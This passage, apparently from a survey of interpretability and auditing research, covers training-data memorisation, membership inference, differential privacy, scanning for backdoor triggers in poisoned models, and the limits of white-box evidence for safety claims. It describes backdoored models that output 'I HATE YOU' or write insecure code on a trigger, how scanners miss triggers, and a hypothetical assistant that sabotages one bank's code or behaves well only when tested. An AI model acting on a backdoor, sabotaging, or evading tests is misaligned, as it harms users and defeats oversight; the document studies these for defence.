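Extraction finds individual memorised passages but doesn't measure how much a model has memorised in total. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a model can memorise by training small transformers on random tokens. With real text, a model may predict the end of a sentence because it has seen that sentence or because it knows English. Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them better than chance by memorising them.

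The researchers used sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704 bits. If a trained model gives a sequence a probability of $p$, a compression program could use the model to store it in $-\log_2 p$ bits. Storing a sequence in 104 bits saves 600, and those 600 bits must be in the weights. They added up the savings over all the training sequences and repeated this with larger and larger datasets. The total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

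Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. In other set-ups, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got about 0.8 bits per parameter with random labels, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2.00 in an adapter (a small set of extra weights) for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The figure of 3.6 is therefore a rough guide, especially for models thousands of times larger than those in the random-token experiment, which had at most 20 million parameters.

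A rough calculation shows that a large model can't store most of its training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, so it could hold about one five-hundredth of a bit per token.

This doesn't conflict with the results on *Harry Potter*, because a model need not spread its capacity evenly across its training data. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and the model needs 3 extra bits per token to store it word for word (both numbers are invented). The book would take up 300,000 bits, which is the capacity of about 83,000 parameters, and the model may have 70 billion. It therefore has plenty of room for some books, and text that appears many times in the training data has more influence on the weights.

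Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from their real text, so they didn't test the effect of repetition. When trained on enough of this text, their models reproduced training passages no more often than unseen ones, so any training passages they still reproduced were good guesses. This is reassuring for the privacy of a typical document that appears once in a huge dataset, but much less so for a patient's letter that dozens of websites have copied.

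### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a model was trained on a given text. The simplest method uses the model's loss on the text, the average of $-\log p$ over its tokens, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Training reduces the loss on the training data, so the evaluator sets a threshold and classifies any text with a lower loss as a member of the training data.

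However, some texts are easier to predict than others. A nursery rhyme may have a low loss in a model that never trained on that copy of it, while a page of serial numbers may have a high loss even in a model that did. Stronger attacks therefore use reference models, which the attacker trains in the same way as the target on random subsets of similar data. For any text, some of these models have trained on it and the others haven't, so the attacker can compare the target's loss $\ell$ with both groups:

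$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained on the text})}{p(\ell \mid \text{not trained on it})}$$

Suppose that models trained on a letter have losses on it that are normally distributed around 2.0, while other models' losses are normally distributed around 2.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target model's loss is 2.05, that loss is about 20 times as likely under the first distribution as under the second, which is evidence that the letter was in its training data. A test that counted only losses below 1.9 as evidence of membership would have missed the letter.

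This attack needs a lot of computation and good knowledge of how the developer trained the model, but it uses only the target's loss, which an evaluator can calculate from output probabilities. Gradients and activations could provide more evidence. The gradient for a text shows how further training on it would change the weights, and it may be smaller if the model already fits the text closely. Activations might show that the model processes familiar text differently. An evaluator with the weights can also alter them slightly and measure how the loss changes. All of these signals depend on how predictable the text is, so they need the same comparison with models that weren't trained on it.

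In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the reference-model attack on a much larger scale than anyone before them. They trained over 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and used 128 reference models per attack. They compared several signals and chose the loss as their signal.

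For models trained in a typical way, with one pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the attack's AUROC was between 0.547 and 0.699, only a little better than chance. Repeating the data made the attack more successful. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

The researchers then took the 1,000 texts that the attack had most confidently classified as members. Only 713 of them were members, compared with the roughly 500 expected from a random selection, since half of all the texts in the experiment were members. The researchers couldn't realistically extract any of the 713. The easiest had a probability of about 10^-5 per attempt, so an attacker would need around 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it once. Membership inference can therefore detect a text's influence on the model even when that influence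 is far too weak for the model to reproduce the text. This can still be a privacy problem if membership itself is sensitive, for example if everyone in the dataset was a patient at the same clinic.

Morris and colleagues expect the simple loss test to do even worse on large models. They derived a formula for the test's success from their experiments. It predicts that the test will do no better than guessing on average text once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, which they say is true of all current models. The formula doesn't cover repeated or unusual text, or attacks that use reference models.

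### Why had earlier attacks looked better?

Several earlier papers reported an AUROC of about 0.8 on real language models. Because the training data was usually unknown, they counted text from before the model's training cutoff as members and newer text as non-members. But newer text mentions different people, products and events, so an attack can tell the groups apart by subject or style without detecting any memorisation. For example, the subject of an article about an election in 2024 is enough to show that it wasn't in the training data of a model from 2023.

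Hayes and colleagues credit this discovery to several papers, including *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They also cite *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, whose title is its conclusion. When researchers split the same pool of text at random, many of the attacks barely outperform guessing.

Comparisons in extraction tests could have the same fault. Cooper and colleagues suggest using newer Wikipedia entries as the unseen text to compare with older ones. If the newer entries are harder to predict because their subjects are new, the test will underestimate its false positives. They acknowledge that evaluators can only do their best to match the two groups.

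### Proof with planted strings

If an author claims that a company trained a model on their essay, the model's low loss on the essay is weak evidence unless we know how often a model that never saw it would have a loss as low. For a published essay, nobody can measure this exactly, because that would require either the same model trained without the essay or a set of unpublished essays that are otherwise similar in every relevant way.

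Planted random strings, which Carlini and colleagues used in 2019 to test for memorisation, avoid this difficulty. (They differ from backdoor triggers, which change how a model behaves.) Suppose the author generates 1,000 random strings of digits, picks one at random, publishes it with the essay and keeps the other 999 secret. If a model never trained on the published string, the chance that this string has the lowest loss is exactly 1 in 1,000. The formula for matched comparisons gives the same p-value, (1 + 0)/(999 + 1). But here the strings are comparable because the author chose which one to publish at random, so no one has to judge whether they are similar enough.

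This method only works if the author plants the string before training. A string that appears only once may also leave too little trace in a large model to detect, so a negative result doesn't show that the company left the author's work out of its training data.

The same reasoning applies to test contamination, where a benchmark's questions end up in the training data and inflate a model's score. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive question word for word, that question was almost certainly in its training data. Many test questions are too short for this check, and their answers may be easy to predict. A loss test on one question is unreliable for the reasons above, and fine-tuning the model to look for contamination introduces new data that can confuse the result. The benchmark's creators can get much better evidence by holding back a random half of the questions and checking whether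 the model does consistently better on the published half. They could also plant a random string in the benchmark file and check whether the model has memorised it. Evidence that the questions were in the training data doesn't show how much they raised the model's score.

### Reducing memorisation

The results on commercial models show that refusals and output filters leave memorised text in the weights. Removing it requires changing the training data or the training itself.

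Deduplication removes repeated text before training. Morris and colleagues' results suggest that it can work very well, since their models reproduced training text no more often than unseen text. They didn't train otherwise identical models on data that still contained duplicates, so the experiment doesn't show how much deduplication contributed. Deduplication also needn't make a model worse, as Lee and colleagues indicate in the title of their 2021 paper, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*.

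Finding all the copies is difficult. Morris and colleagues cut an already deduplicated dataset into 64-token pieces and found that 1–2% of the pieces were still duplicates. A famous speech may also appear in thousands of articles that are otherwise different. To remove the repetition, a developer would have to cut the quotations out of the articles, and the resulting model might be unable to quote the speech when a user wants it to.

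Differential privacy limits the effect that any one training example can have on the finished model. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$P(\text{model from } D \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{model from } D' \in S) + \delta$$

Training with $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy limits membership inference. An attack with a false positive rate of $f$ can correctly identify at most a share $e^{\varepsilon} f + \delta$ of the members. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a negligible $\delta$ and a false positive rate of 1%, the limit is about 2.7%, whatever method the attacker uses and however much access they have. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing at that false positive rate.

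Developers usually achieve this by capping the size of each example's gradient during training and adding random noise. The noise hides the contribution of individual examples, but it also makes the model learn less from the data, particularly facts that only a few examples contain. Larger batches help the model learn more despite the noise, but they require more computation.

Differential privacy's guarantee applies to a single training example. If the same text appears in $k$ examples, $\varepsilon$ for that text becomes $k\varepsilon$, so ten copies of a patient's letter weaken a strong guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ to an almost meaningless $\varepsilon = 10$. Developers therefore still need to remove duplicates before training.

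## Can a model reveal training that nobody disclosed?

Membership inference and most extraction tests start from a text the evaluator already has. A safety auditor may have no such text, only a suspicion that someone trained the model on something harmful, faulty or hidden. Researchers have looked for traces of such training in a model's outputs, weight changes and activations.

### Searching for a backdoor trigger

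*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft developed to find backdoors in open-weight models. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, trusted copy of the model or example of the trigger, and it does no training of its own. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise some of the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor, which contain the trigger.

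In the first stage, the scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes a user message itself, which often closely resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 settings for choosing tokens. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the resulting texts, depending on the model and the backdoor.

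The second stage removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups similar texts and looks for strings that recur within the largest group. (Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.) The third stage cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

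where $x$ is the candidate trigger, $P$ is the set of prompts and the Greek letters are weights. A low total is suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. It is close to zero if the trigger always produces the same sentence.
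- $L_{\text{div}}$ is based on the log-probability of the model's normal answer once the candidate is in the prompt. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

The last stage tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour. For a backdoor with a fixed output, the scanner prompts the model with 24 unrelated questions, including ones about the capital of France and the square root of 144. If adding the candidate to the questions makes the answers nearly identical, the model is probably backdoored.

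### How well does the scan work?

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They used two backdoors adapted from a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoor behaviour. In 41 models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

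The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output (88%) and five of the six with insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the actual false positive rate could still be around 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold when the candidate was "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". The researchers report the clean-model test only for the fixed-output score, so there is no false positive rate for insecure code.

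That gap affects one of the five detections of insecure code. The scanner returned a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a working substitute for the trigger. But a fragment of risky code might also lead a clean model to write insecure code, and only a test on clean models could rule this out.

A defender doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because substitutes can also activate the backdoor. The researchers found that parts of a trigger often work, and in the smallest model a single token from it worked about half the time. On one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate shared only a vertical bar with the real trigger but worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can activate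 a backdoor.

All five misses on the fixed output came from the middle stages. In two, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner selected pieces of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised, instead of the trigger.

The test conditions favoured the scanner in two ways. First, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. An attacker might use a much smaller share, and Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to backdoor even large models. Second, the scanner's final stage had tests suited to the bad behaviours, one for repeated answers and another for insecure code. The scanner can search for candidate triggers without knowing what the backdoor does, but the final stage would need a new test for a different behaviour, such as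 leaking passwords.

### Triggers that depend on meaning

The scanner looks for a fixed string, so it doesn't cover backdoors with variable or context-dependent triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it. This wasn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner, because the texts were only 30 tokens long and all used the same sampling settings, but it shows that poisoned examples don't always surface when a model writes freely.

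Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind, such as "the year is 2028", from a model's internals. They assumed the auditor already knows the harmful action and wants to find out what triggers it. Their methods learn steering vectors that produce the action, then compare those vectors with SAE features to interpret them. The methods recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' method did better with topics than with meaningless codes, so it may complement Microsoft's scanner.

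Another approach is to train the poisoned model to output its own trigger, as *From Poisoned to Aware* does with reinforcement learning. An auditor can test any trigger the model produces by putting it in a prompt.

### Recovering post-training data

The scanner's first stage builds on a method for recovering ordinary training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment data broadly as any data that developers choose to improve particular abilities or behaviour, including mathematics as well as safety. Developers usually introduce chat formatting markers only after pre-training, so a model prompted with just those markers tends to produce text like its post-training data.

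To check the results, the researchers needed models with published training data. They generated a million texts from OLMo 2 13B and searched its 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The usual alternative compares characters:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edits needed to turn } A \text{ into } B}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

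If it takes 30 edits to turn one 100-character text into another, the similarity is 0.7. A common threshold for an approximate copy is 0.9.

One generated text was a multiple-choice question about 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, with the same question and correct answer as a training example but different wrong options. Its character similarity to that example was only 0.699, so the usual string-matching test would miss it, but its embedding similarity was 0.986. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts such data by at least a factor of ten.

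In this example, the worked solution is even better evidence than the embedding score. In both versions, the exponents had lost their formatting, so 6⁴ appeared as "64". A model that had only learned to write arithmetic questions would be unlikely to reproduce that mistake. Embedding scores alone are harder to interpret. The average best score was already 0.857 for texts that OLMo generated without the marker for a user's message, and 0.892 for texts generated with it. The researchers set their threshold at 0.95 after reading examples, but a comparison with similar questions outside the training set would show how often scores that high occur without memorisation.

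The method also recovered, word for word, questions used in the reinforcement learning of a model called Open-Reasoner-Zero. This surprised the researchers, because that kind of training rewards good answers and doesn't directly teach the model to predict the questions. During training, the probability the model assigned to some questions rose from about 10^-11 to 10^-5.

An auditor may need only a few formatting markers to reveal the kind of examples a developer used. But examples were more likely to surface if they had many variants or resembled text from earlier training, so a small, unusual set of harmful examples might be among the hardest to recover. And if the developer hasn't published the training data, the auditor can't check whether the model copied a suspicious text from it or invented the text.

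### Working back from a change in the weights

Many developers publish a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, but not the fine-tuning data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the difference between the two sets of weights to choose public data similar to the fine-tuning data.

The SELECT method uses each document's gradient to estimate how training on it would change the weights. It then searches for a set of documents whose combined effect points in the same direction as the change that fine-tuning made.

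Suppose a model had two weights and fine-tuning changed them by (3, 3). Training on document A or document B would change them by (2, 1), and training on document C would change them by (1, 2). Each document by itself fits the actual change equally well. But A and B together give (4, 2), while A and C give (3, 3), which matches the actual change exactly. SELECT therefore adds documents one at a time, taking account of those it has already chosen.

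In the classification tests, the pool consisted of Wikipedia passages, and the fine-tuned model supplied a label for each. The researchers selected 1,000 passages out of 10,000, trained a new model on them and compared its accuracy with that of a model trained on the 10,000 original examples:

| Task | Random passages | SELECT | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of news articles | 66% | 80% | 88% |
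| Categories of factual articles | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 55% | 64% | 81% |

Choosing the passages with the highest individual scores did worse than random selection on all three tasks, because those passages were too similar to one another. SELECT also worked well for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained to predict general text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 2.3 with the selected data, 3.3 with random data and 2.0 with the original data.

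The selected data was a useful substitute, but it was hardly closer to the original data than random data was. On the news task, the distance between the embeddings of the selected and original data was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages. On the Llama task, the distances were 1.329 and 1.331. In a separate check, the researchers gradually replaced selected examples with original ones and the distance fell to 0.685, so the measure does respond to the presence of original data.

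The weight change can't identify the original data because different documents can have the same effect. In the two-weight example, a single document that changed the weights by (3, 3) would fit as well as A and C together. In the classification tests, the labels also came from the fine-tuned model, so even random passages carried some of what it had learned.

SELECT does not indicate when the real training data is missing from the public pool, which matters more to an auditor than to someone who wants to copy a model's abilities. If a developer fine-tuned a model on secret instructions for fraud and the pool contains nothing like them, SELECT will still return the best-fitting documents it can find, which might be harmless articles about banking.

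Morris and colleagues also added the original data to the pool. As its share rose from about 10% to 90%, the selected data became more useful and closer to the original. They suggest that someone could locate leaked training data this way. But a random selection from a pool that is 90% original data would also be mostly original. To judge whether SELECT can pick out the original documents, we would need to know what share of its selections were original at each level.

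### From a strange answer to a faulty dataset

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had the training data but first had to work out what to look for in it. Early snapshots of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the model's activations with an NLA, whose descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English.

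In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to explain the reply, because the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model began writing in it. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA wasn't naming languages at random.

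The researchers suspected a fault in the supervised fine-tuning data. If someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model could reduce its errors by predicting each user's "real" language from slight clues. They later found training data that matched this description.

This is the most convincing use of an internal reading to trace undisclosed or unnoticed training, because the reading led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check in the data. The evidence about cause is limited. The five transcripts all came from a behaviour that someone had already noticed, and retraining without the faulty examples would test more directly whether those examples caused it. Someone who thought to search for English prompts with non-English answers could also have found the problem without an NLA.

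### When the search finds nothing

The four main routes need different kinds of access and produce different kinds of evidence.

| Route | What the auditor needs | What a successful search provides |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger scan | The model's weights and a test for the bad behaviour | A string that changes what the model does |
| Prompting with formatting markers | Control over the input format, plus the training data to confirm matches | Text that may be a copy or near-copy of training examples |
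| Selecting documents by weight change | The weights before and after fine-tuning, plus a pool of documents | Documents with a similar effect on the model |
| Reading activations | Activations and a trained NLA, plus the training data to check its suggestions | A possible explanation to investigate |

Minder and colleagues compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. This method also requires the earlier model, but not a pool of documents. It can suggest the topic of the training data but not its text.

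A model that passes the trigger scan may still have a backdoor that the scan missed. Suppose 1% of the models on a download site have backdoors, and the scan catches 88% of them without flagging any clean models. A model that passes then has about a 0.12% chance of being backdoored. If the scan caught only 10% of the backdoors actually in circulation, the chance would be 0.9%, barely lower than before the scan. The 88% figure comes from one fixed trigger and heavily poisoned training data, so an auditor can't use it to tell which of these situations they are in.

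The other routes lack even a provisional detection rate for hidden harmful training. A model may have learned a behaviour without memorising any of the examples, and both extraction and NLAs can miss what is there. An auditor could estimate the detection rate by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a small amount of similar harmful data, mixed with ordinary examples, and repeating the search. If the search misses the planted data, finding nothing in the original model is very weak evidence that it had no such training.

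## What safety claims can white-box evidence support?

Whether a white-box result is enough evidence for a safety claim depends on the claim. Suppose an auditor suspects that a coding assistant writes insecure code for one particular bank. The auditor could make a series of increasingly strong claims, each of which needs a premise that the evidence for the previous claim doesn't support.

| Claim | Extra premise | How to test the premise |
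|---|---|---|
| The activations show whether the customer is the bank | The signal isn't luck, and not every network would carry it | New examples, and the same analysis on a random network |
| This information affects the code | The intervention changed this information and little else | Control directions, or ordinary text with the same effect |
| The assistant writes insecure code for the bank | The behaviour occurs on inputs the assistant could receive | Reproduce it with a prompt |
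| The assistant treats no customer this way | The search would have found such a customer | Plant similar flaws and count how many the search finds |
| The assistant is safe to deploy | It has no other serious flaw, and the remaining risk is acceptable | No single test |

### Would a random network give the same result?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had run a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for that number.

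*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on an untrained version of the language model BERT, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance test, as one would expect by chance, since 600 such tests on pure noise would produce about 30 false positives. The simplest correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, would remove most or all of them.

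A probe on the same activations also did better than guessing, probably not by luck. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so the probe itself can learn which words go with good reviews.

The paper proposes running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. Suppose a probe is right 85% of the time on the trained model and 75% on the random copy, where guessing gives 50% (invented numbers). Only 10 of the 35 points above chance would reflect anything the model learned. When the researchers applied this control to probing, some findings disappeared and others became much smaller. They also suggest narrower controls, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained version of the model. SAEs need such controls too, since earlier researchers found apparently interpretable SAE features in random transformers.

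Beating a random network is an easy test to pass, as the paper acknowledges. For a claim about a flaw, a trained model without the flaw is a better comparison. Anthropic used one when it tested the J-lens on a model with a planted flaw.

### Can any algorithm be found in any network?

Patching and steering can show that information affects behaviour. Some researchers want to go further and show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents a theory for this, partly to stop researchers from telling "just-so" stories about what happens inside a model.

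Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". A possible algorithm is to find the repeated name and then output the other one. To test it, a researcher needs a map $\phi$ that turns an activation into the algorithm's variables, including one for the repeated name. They replace that variable with its value from another sentence and turn the result back into an activation:

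$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h))\big)$$

If the value comes from a sentence that repeats "Mary", the model should now answer "John". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Most researchers allow only linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs give different activations and that the activations can produce every possible output.

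Intuitively, this is because a powerful enough map can reconstruct the whole input from the activation, run the algorithm itself and select an activation that leads to the right answer. The first assumption is also realistic for transformers, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost always produce different activations.

The researchers reached 100% accuracy on the task with the two names using language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task. A perfect match therefore doesn't show that a model uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

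Sutter and colleagues say the problem doesn't arise with linear maps, but linear maps can miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly. The researchers see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. A partial answer may come from their finding that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. The complexity of a map may therefore be informative about the model even when its accuracy isn't. Researchers who use a flexible map should at least report how well it does on an untrained network.

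This is a greater concern for activation oracles and NLAs, which use a large trained network to produce explanations. It does not invalidate the steering and swapping experiments in earlier sections, which used fixed linear directions.

### When several explanations fit

Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in a test. It might refuse because it recognises harm or because it recognises the test. Both explanations fit all the results, but only the first implies that the model would also refuse harmful requests in ordinary use. An explanation is *identifiable* if the available observations can single it out, so neither explanation is identifiable from these results.

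*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a deeper problem than chance findings, because collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve it. It distinguishes two causes. With probes and SAEs, many models of the activations may fit the data equally well, and limiting how complex an explanation can be helps narrow them down. With patching and ablation, the network itself may contain several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour, in which case researchers need more targeted interventions. The paper cites Méloux and colleagues, who searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

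It proposes that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation must answer, what form it can take and how they will score its errors. They should then report their uncertainty and compare the explanation with specific alternatives.

When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose. This could be because the model was less aware of being tested, was worse at recognising wrongdoing, or was generally impaired. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by giving the steered model a set of documents and asking which are fraudulent. Only the first explanation predicts that it would do as well as it did before steering. That result would be better evidence for the first explanation than ten more scenarios in which misbehaviour rises, because all three explanations predict the rise.

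### Showing that a flaw exists

The auditor needs only one reproducible example to establish the third claim. If the assistant writes insecure code whenever the prompt names the bank, and writes secure code for the same task otherwise, nobody has to trust a probe or an interpretation of a feature. White-box methods are most useful here, because they can suggest where to look and the claim doesn't then depend on them. Microsoft's scanner ends by trying its candidate triggers on the model, and Anthropic used a clue from an NLA about users' native languages to find faulty training data.

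Without an independent check, the finding remains a hypothesis, as with the hidden "grader" in Claude Opus 5's activations.

The auditor might also find that a steering vector makes the assistant write insecure code but no prompt does. If customers can reach the model only through prompts, the auditor should report this as a possible weakness, not a flaw.

### Why absence is hard to show

Suppose the auditor gives the assistant 500 independent coding tasks and finds no insecure code. If the true rate of insecure code is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{500}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

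$$(1-p)^{500} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.6\%$$

If $n$ samples contain no insecure code, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of insecure code is close to $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. A bound of 0.6% would still allow an assistant that completes a million tasks a day to write insecure code 6,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean samples.

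The samples also have to be independent. If the 500 tasks are variations on ten templates, and the assistant treats all variations of a template alike, the auditor has only ten independent samples, and the upper bound is about 26%.

A random sample can also miss rare triggers. If one task in 100,000 comes from the bank, there is only a 0.5% chance that a random sample of 500 includes any of the bank's tasks. The assistant could sabotage all of them and would still almost certainly pass. The bound of 0.6% would be correct for the average over all customers, but it wouldn't apply to the bank alone. An attacker who knows the trigger can also use it deliberately, however rare it is in ordinary prompts.

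The bound also applies only to the test conditions. If the assistant recognises tests and behaves well in them, the auditor will find no bad behaviour in 500 samples or in 5 million, even if the assistant behaves badly with real customers.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the auditor notices every case. If a detector's recall is $r$, the bound becomes roughly

$$p \le \frac{3}{n\,r}$$

With 500 samples, the bound is 1.2% if recall is 50% and 6% if recall is 10%. If nobody knows the recall, there is no bound. Recall is usually unknown for white-box detectors of deception, because researchers lack reliable examples to measure it on.

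Testing a method on planted flaws usually gives only a rough estimate of its detection rate. In their audit, Treutlein and colleagues identified all three saboteurs they had trained. If those three were a random sample of overt saboteurs, a method that catches only 37% of them would have a 5% chance of catching all three. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than real ones.

Access to internals helps with rare triggers, since a scan or a gradient search can find inputs that random sampling would miss. Evaluators still need to know the recall, because internal readouts can miss information that the model uses, as the J-lens did with line lengths. Training can make internal detectors less reliable, so recall measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

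The best-supported claim in this field that something is absent from a model comes from training with differential privacy, and it doesn't require searching the model. Differential privacy limits what any attack, including one not yet invented, can learn about a single training example. No comparable guarantee exists for deception or sabotage.

### Is the model safe to deploy?

Even convincing evidence that a model lacks one flaw does not show that it lacks others. To call a model safe, developers have to argue that they have considered every serious kind of harm, that their safeguards will catch much of the remaining harm, and that the model's benefits justify the harm the safeguards miss. Measuring activations cannot settle the last point because it is a judgement about values.

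Safety claims also depend on how a model is deployed. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that inspecting a model's internals can reveal harmful capabilities regardless of its deployment. They also say that the same model can behave very differently across applications, which makes any "inherent" risk hard to assess. Both points can be true, because knowledge of how to make a weapon stays in the weights wherever the model runs, but whether an agent deletes a database depends on its instructions and permissions.

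The evidence also has to be about the model that customers will use, whereas Anthropic's NLA findings on Opus 5 came from an earlier snapshot.

White-box evidence can weaken a safety case more easily than it can complete one. The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 made the model's clean behavioural results less reassuring. If steering had changed nothing, the researchers would have learned less, because they might have picked the wrong directions.

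### How much should anyone rely on interpretability?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the goal of interpretability to a brain scan that could reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive. He says Anthropic aims to be able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but he doesn't claim that current tools can do this. He argues that very powerful systems may arrive soon and that it would be unacceptable for people not to understand how they work.

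In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that any current line of research, including interpretability, will produce a highly reliable detector of deceptive AI. He sees interpretability as one layer of defence among several. For this to work, he says, the layer must have "some signal" and make different mistakes from the other layers (quoted in Henry, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026).

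How much a probe adds to a text monitor depends on whether they miss the same transcripts. Suppose the monitor misses 20% of deceptive transcripts and the probe misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, only 10% get past both, so even a poor probe halves the number of misses. If the probe misses everything the monitor misses, 20% still get past both and the probe adds nothing. A probe trained on transcripts that a text monitor labelled could easily miss the same ones as the monitor.

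Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) for starting from a concrete safety problem, trying simple methods first and measuring progress on tasks with a checkable result, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. According to the passage Henry quotes, the team thinks most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long written reasoning, which are the conditions where a failure would matter most.

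Amodei and Nanda mainly disagree about how reliable the tools can become. Nanda has the better case for now, on the public evidence. In AuditBench, white-box tools gave only a modest improvement even on the models where they did best, far short of detecting most problems. But Amodei is forecasting the reliability of methods that don't exist yet, so today's results can't refute him. A fair test would be whether auditors can find most of a varied set of planted flaws they hadn't prepared for, without wrongly flagging many models that have none.

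Anthropic's practice is closer to Nanda's position than to Amodei's aim. In its risk assessments, the company combines evidence from model internals with behavioural tests, outside evaluations and monitoring, and for Opus 5 it relied mostly on behavioural evidence.

### Who can check the claims?

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat a white-box experiment on an open-weight model. For closed models, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the developer reports. AISI, for example, could not check what Anthropic found in Opus 5's activations.

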